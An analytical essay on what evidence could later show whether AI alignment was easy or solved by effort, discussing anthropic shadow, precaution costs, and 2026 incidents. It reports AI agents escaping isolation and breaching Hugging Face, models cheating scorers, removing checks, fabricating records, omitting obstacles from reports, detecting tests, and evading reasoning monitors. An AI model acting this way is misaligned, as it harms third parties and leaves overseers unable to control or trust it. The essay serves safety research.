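In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a similar effect in the Earth's history and called it the *anthropic shadow*. They argued that the geological record makes disasters such as asteroid impacts look rarer than they are, because an impact bad enough to prevent human existence can't be in our past. Suppose 50 out of 100 planets suffer a huge impact, and observers later appear on only 5 of those but on all 50 of the planets without an impact. Of the 55 planets with observers, only 5, or 9 per cent, have had an impact, while the true rate is 50 per cent.

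Someone might apply this to AI and say that survivors should treat their own survival as given. In the four-hypothesis example, suppose every visible failure would kill everyone. Survivors would then always have seen a quiet decade, even if the problem was unsolved and visible. Their credence that it was unsolved and visible would end at 28 per cent instead of 2, slightly higher than it began.

Critics of the anthropic shadow, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that survival creates a bias of this kind. An older example by the philosopher John Leslie shows why survival should not be ignored. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and every shot misses. She should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though she could not have observed any other outcome, because her survival was far more likely if they did.

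The AI case resembles the firing squad more than the asteroids. People exist before the transition and can write down how likely they think survival is under each hypothesis. They then have no reason to discard the result just because they would not have been around to see a different one. The problem is also smaller because a transition that killed a million people would not count as smooth, but most people would survive it. If only half of visible failures caused extinction, even an observer who took survival for granted would end with a credence of under 4 per cent.

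The selection effect distorts forecasters' track records. If somebody predicts extinction and is right, nobody will be left to give them credit, so every such forecast on record will look like a mistake. Comparing the probabilities that forecasters gave would be fairer. After a good outcome, someone who put the risk at 10 per cent would look only slightly worse than someone who said 1 per cent.

### Stopping too early, or never

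People will probably be tempted to cut safety work well before any ten-year test is over. While they can still check and correct AI systems, a quiet early stage is likely whichever hypothesis is true. If its probability were 0.98, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 under the four hypotheses, each would end with a credence between 24 and 26 per cent. Anyone who cut safety work because they took that stage as proof that alignment was easy would be acting on almost no evidence, just as more capable systems arrived.

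Cutting safety work would do the most damage if it had been preventing problems. Organisations disbanded their Y2K teams in January 2000 at little risk because the date had passed. AI developers have no date after which the risk is over, and Leike warns that as AI takes over more of the research, capabilities might improve so quickly that little time is left to work out how to align superintelligence.

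The opposite mistake is to take unnecessary precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures partly for this reason. Barak points out that restricting powerful models to a few trusted groups may reduce misuse but concentrate power in those groups. An unnecessary delay would also postpone any medical and economic benefits of AI.

Suppose a precaution costs 100 billion dollars a year, and a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If alignment is hard, the precaution lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 1 trillion dollars a year. If alignment is easy, the precaution achieves nothing. Counting only money, it is worth keeping as long as we think the chance that alignment is hard is above 10 per cent.

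Quiet years would take a long time to bring the credence that low. Suppose an observer is evenly divided between "easy" and "solved by effort", and each further decade of precautions has the same chances of staying quiet as in the table. The credence in "hard" would not fall below 10 per cent for 16 decades. People who relied on the quiet alone would therefore keep taking the precaution for 160 years, even if alignment had been easy from the start.

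## Which evidence gathered now could settle the question later?

Years without serious problems would alone take a very long time to show that alignment had been easy. Other evidence could show it much sooner, but people have to record most of it while the work is going on. As of 2026, AI developers have produced a good deal of useful evidence, though much of it lacks details that a later reader would need.

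### Faults caught before release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its limits.

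The GPT-6.1 Astra case resembles a Y2K clock test, since the developer found the fault before it did any damage. Like the British ministry with its Rapier missiles, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the fault, although it does benefit from a reputation for caution. But we don't know how large the fault was. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original press report did not name. Kraft's count was more informative because it covered everything the company had tested.

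Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The quoted comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much OpenAI repaired in those two months.

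Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and found it more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results could be right, because a model might behave better in ordinary work and worse when an attack would help it finish a task, and anyone who had only one of them would be misled.

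OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures in its other models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user. The article gives no rates, so we can't tell from it whether these faults are becoming less common.

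OpenAI says that models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them internally. A record from OpenAI of every model that failed, and why, would be especially useful, because later readers could see whether failures became rarer as models became more capable.

### Failures that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200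 agents that communicated with one another without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

No person told the agents to attack anybody. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to four patterns: cheating to raise their scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI had also switched off protections that it gives its customers.

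The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI stresses that agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had found an answer. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

In some ways the incident resembles the early Y2K failures that prompted repairs, such as the card terminal failures that led Visa to threaten its banks with fines. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August while it added stricter safeguards. As at the Sheffield laboratory, staff had also missed earlier signs. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face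 breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

But a card terminal stayed fixed once a bank had repaired it. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The company had become much faster at detecting an escape, but it still couldn't reliably prevent one.

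These events show that capable agents can do real harm when developers leave off some safeguards. They are weaker evidence about how much effort prevention requires. Part of the remedy may take little effort, such as removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for giving up. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the July activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

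A count of incidents will not show whether the problem is growing. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting them internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Less than two weeks later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. The models may have been misbehaving more, or the companies may have been searching harder. If they found 20,000 episodes, that would be 1 per cent of two million agent runs but only 0.001 per cent of two billion, so the number of runs searched matters as much as the number of episodes found.

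The independent record of the July incident is also incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on about one week of activity. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or the company's repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that, apart from exceptions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

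According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would learn still more if they could retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour disappeared, which would come close to testing the counterfactual directly.

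### Models that had less safety work

A developer can create a comparison group by running the same model with and without a safeguard. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is good evidence that those protections matter, but we can learn little from it about what alignment training had achieved, because the model was the same in both cases.

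Researchers could measure the effect of safety training by leaving it out of one of two otherwise identical models. They would have to use models too weak to do serious damage, so they could not be sure the result would hold for stronger ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another comparison. Their developers are usually months behind the leading companies, and some do less safety work. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, measured how often models cheated to get a high score. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, at 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models cheated even more often, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

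The differences suggest that capable models needn't cheat often, at least in tests like these. They don't show how much work it takes to prevent cheating, because the published results don't include what each company spent or how it trained its models. The models' ranking also depends on which fault is tested. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon was misled least often, by 2.3 per cent of attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model.

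Spillovers make these comparisons harder to interpret, as they did for countries that had done few Y2K repairs. Developers publish some of their safety methods, so a company with a small safety team can use techniques that others paid to invent. A company can also copy a stronger model's behaviour by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. If the stronger model admits mistakes and refuses dangerous requests, the copy may learn to do the same, even if its developer did no safety work. It may also learn the stronger model's faults. Copying can happen by accident too, because training text collected from the internet now includes a lot of AI output.

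A well-behaved model from a careless developer is therefore only weak evidence that alignment is easy. Bad behaviour is more informative, because it shows that the borrowed protection was not enough. Developers have commercial reasons to limit unauthorised copying, but success would also make the comparison cleaner. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it had strengthened its protections against such copying for GPT-6.2.

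OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach similar capabilities to its July agents soon. Researchers could then make a better comparison by giving such models similar impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment. If models with very different amounts of safety training all gave up peacefully, that would be evidence that the problem was easy.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests before release and comparisons between models are less useful if models behave differently when tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

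Newer results suggest that the ability to recognise tests has spread. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a finding by the lab Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Using open-weight models therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

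A small experiment in November 2026 measured how much a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When a line at the start identified the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days with one main task and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test could greatly understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats elsewhere.

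Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae, the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

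The likely explanation is that models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they then took a genuine warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that this was a test, the success rate did not change significantly, but naming the right purpose raised it substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. Their real cases matched the test cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

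So the earlier assumption that a sound system never fails a test may be wrong. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of sound systems fail because they misread the test, while 45 per cent of faulty ones fail. An observer who starts with a 50 per cent probability of a fault would still be unsure after either result, because a failure would raise that probability only to 69 per cent and a pass would lower it only to 41 per cent.

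The best remedy is to compare tests with real use for each new generation of models, and OpenAI says it is starting to track this gap. Records of real use have a weakness too, because developers rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a claim by Axios' unnamed sources that some unreleased models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. Outsiders can't check that claim or compare models they can't access.

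### What repairs cost

The cost of a Y2K repair fell sharply once programmers had good tools, and the cost of fixing AI models might fall too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from August 2026, covered ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers. If AI systems can reliably repair such failures, fixing known faults could take little effort.

But the study started from failures that someone had already chosen, so it doesn't measure how much work it takes to find a fault that nobody suspects, or one that a model hides. As with Y2K, search and testing may take more work than the repair. Ten failures in today's models are also a small sample for predicting what stronger models will do.

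Figures for total spending on safety would help, but they are hard to find and would be hard to interpret. OpenAI says its response to the July incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a sum. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. That was part of the cost of understanding roughly one week of one incident, and it doesn't include any repairs.

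A single total for AI safety spending would be hard to interpret, just like Y2K budgets that included new computers. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count the cost as safety work or as product development. Hours spent finding, fixing and retesting a particular fault would be easier to compare.

### Forecasts that someone can score

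Expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Some of these experts must be badly wrong, but later readers can tell which ones only if the forecasts gave a date, a probability and a recognisable event. When OpenAI says that other models will "soon" have comparable capabilities, it gives no date after which the forecast could be judged wrong. Surveys that ask for the chance of extinction this century are precise, but nobody can score the answers in time to use the results.

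Forecasts of smaller and more frequent events are more useful. Suppose a pessimist gives a 60 per cent chance each year that an AI agent will escape a developer's isolated environment and enter somebody else's system, while an optimist gives 10 per cent. If it happens in three of the next five years, that record is about 43 times as probable under the pessimist's forecast as under the optimist's. Both forecasters would still have to say beforehand what escapes imply about the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the one whose forecast did worse could accept the result without changing their view of the danger.

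Some published claims are specific enough to check. After reading the GPT-6.2 card, thezvi predicted that, unless OpenAI changed course, future Astra models would always recognise when they were being tested. OpenAI's next few system cards should at least partly show whether that prediction was right.

Developers also make a kind of forecast when they say in advance which capabilities would require stronger protection. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that these thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. The American government has its own framework for evaluating frontier models but is not publishing it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders may never know what officials counted as a pass.

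### What developers must report

The law will preserve some of this evidence. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

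California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must report some incidents even if nobody has been hurt. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

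These rules should make it harder for companies to keep their worst failures quiet, as many organisations did with Y2K. Most faults that developers catch before release will still go unreported, as will many near misses. The public will see only part of what companies report, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries. Mengesha and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents sort failures by cause and harm but not by remedy, so a reader cannot find out how a failure was fixed.

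### Records worth keeping

A later reader could tell an easy problem from a solved one with the following records, preferably held by someone other than the developers:

- each serious fault found before release, with the number of tests run and the harm it could have done
- results from the same tests on a shelved model and on its replacement
- the behaviour of the same model with and without each safeguard, and of small models trained without safety work
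- how often each model recognised tests, and how its behaviour in tests differed from real use
- the sources of each model's training data, including answers copied from other models
- failures in real use, with the number of runs searched and the time taken to detect and stop them
- the time and money spent on finding, fixing and retesting each fault
- dated forecasts with probabilities, including what the forecaster would expect if developers did less safety work
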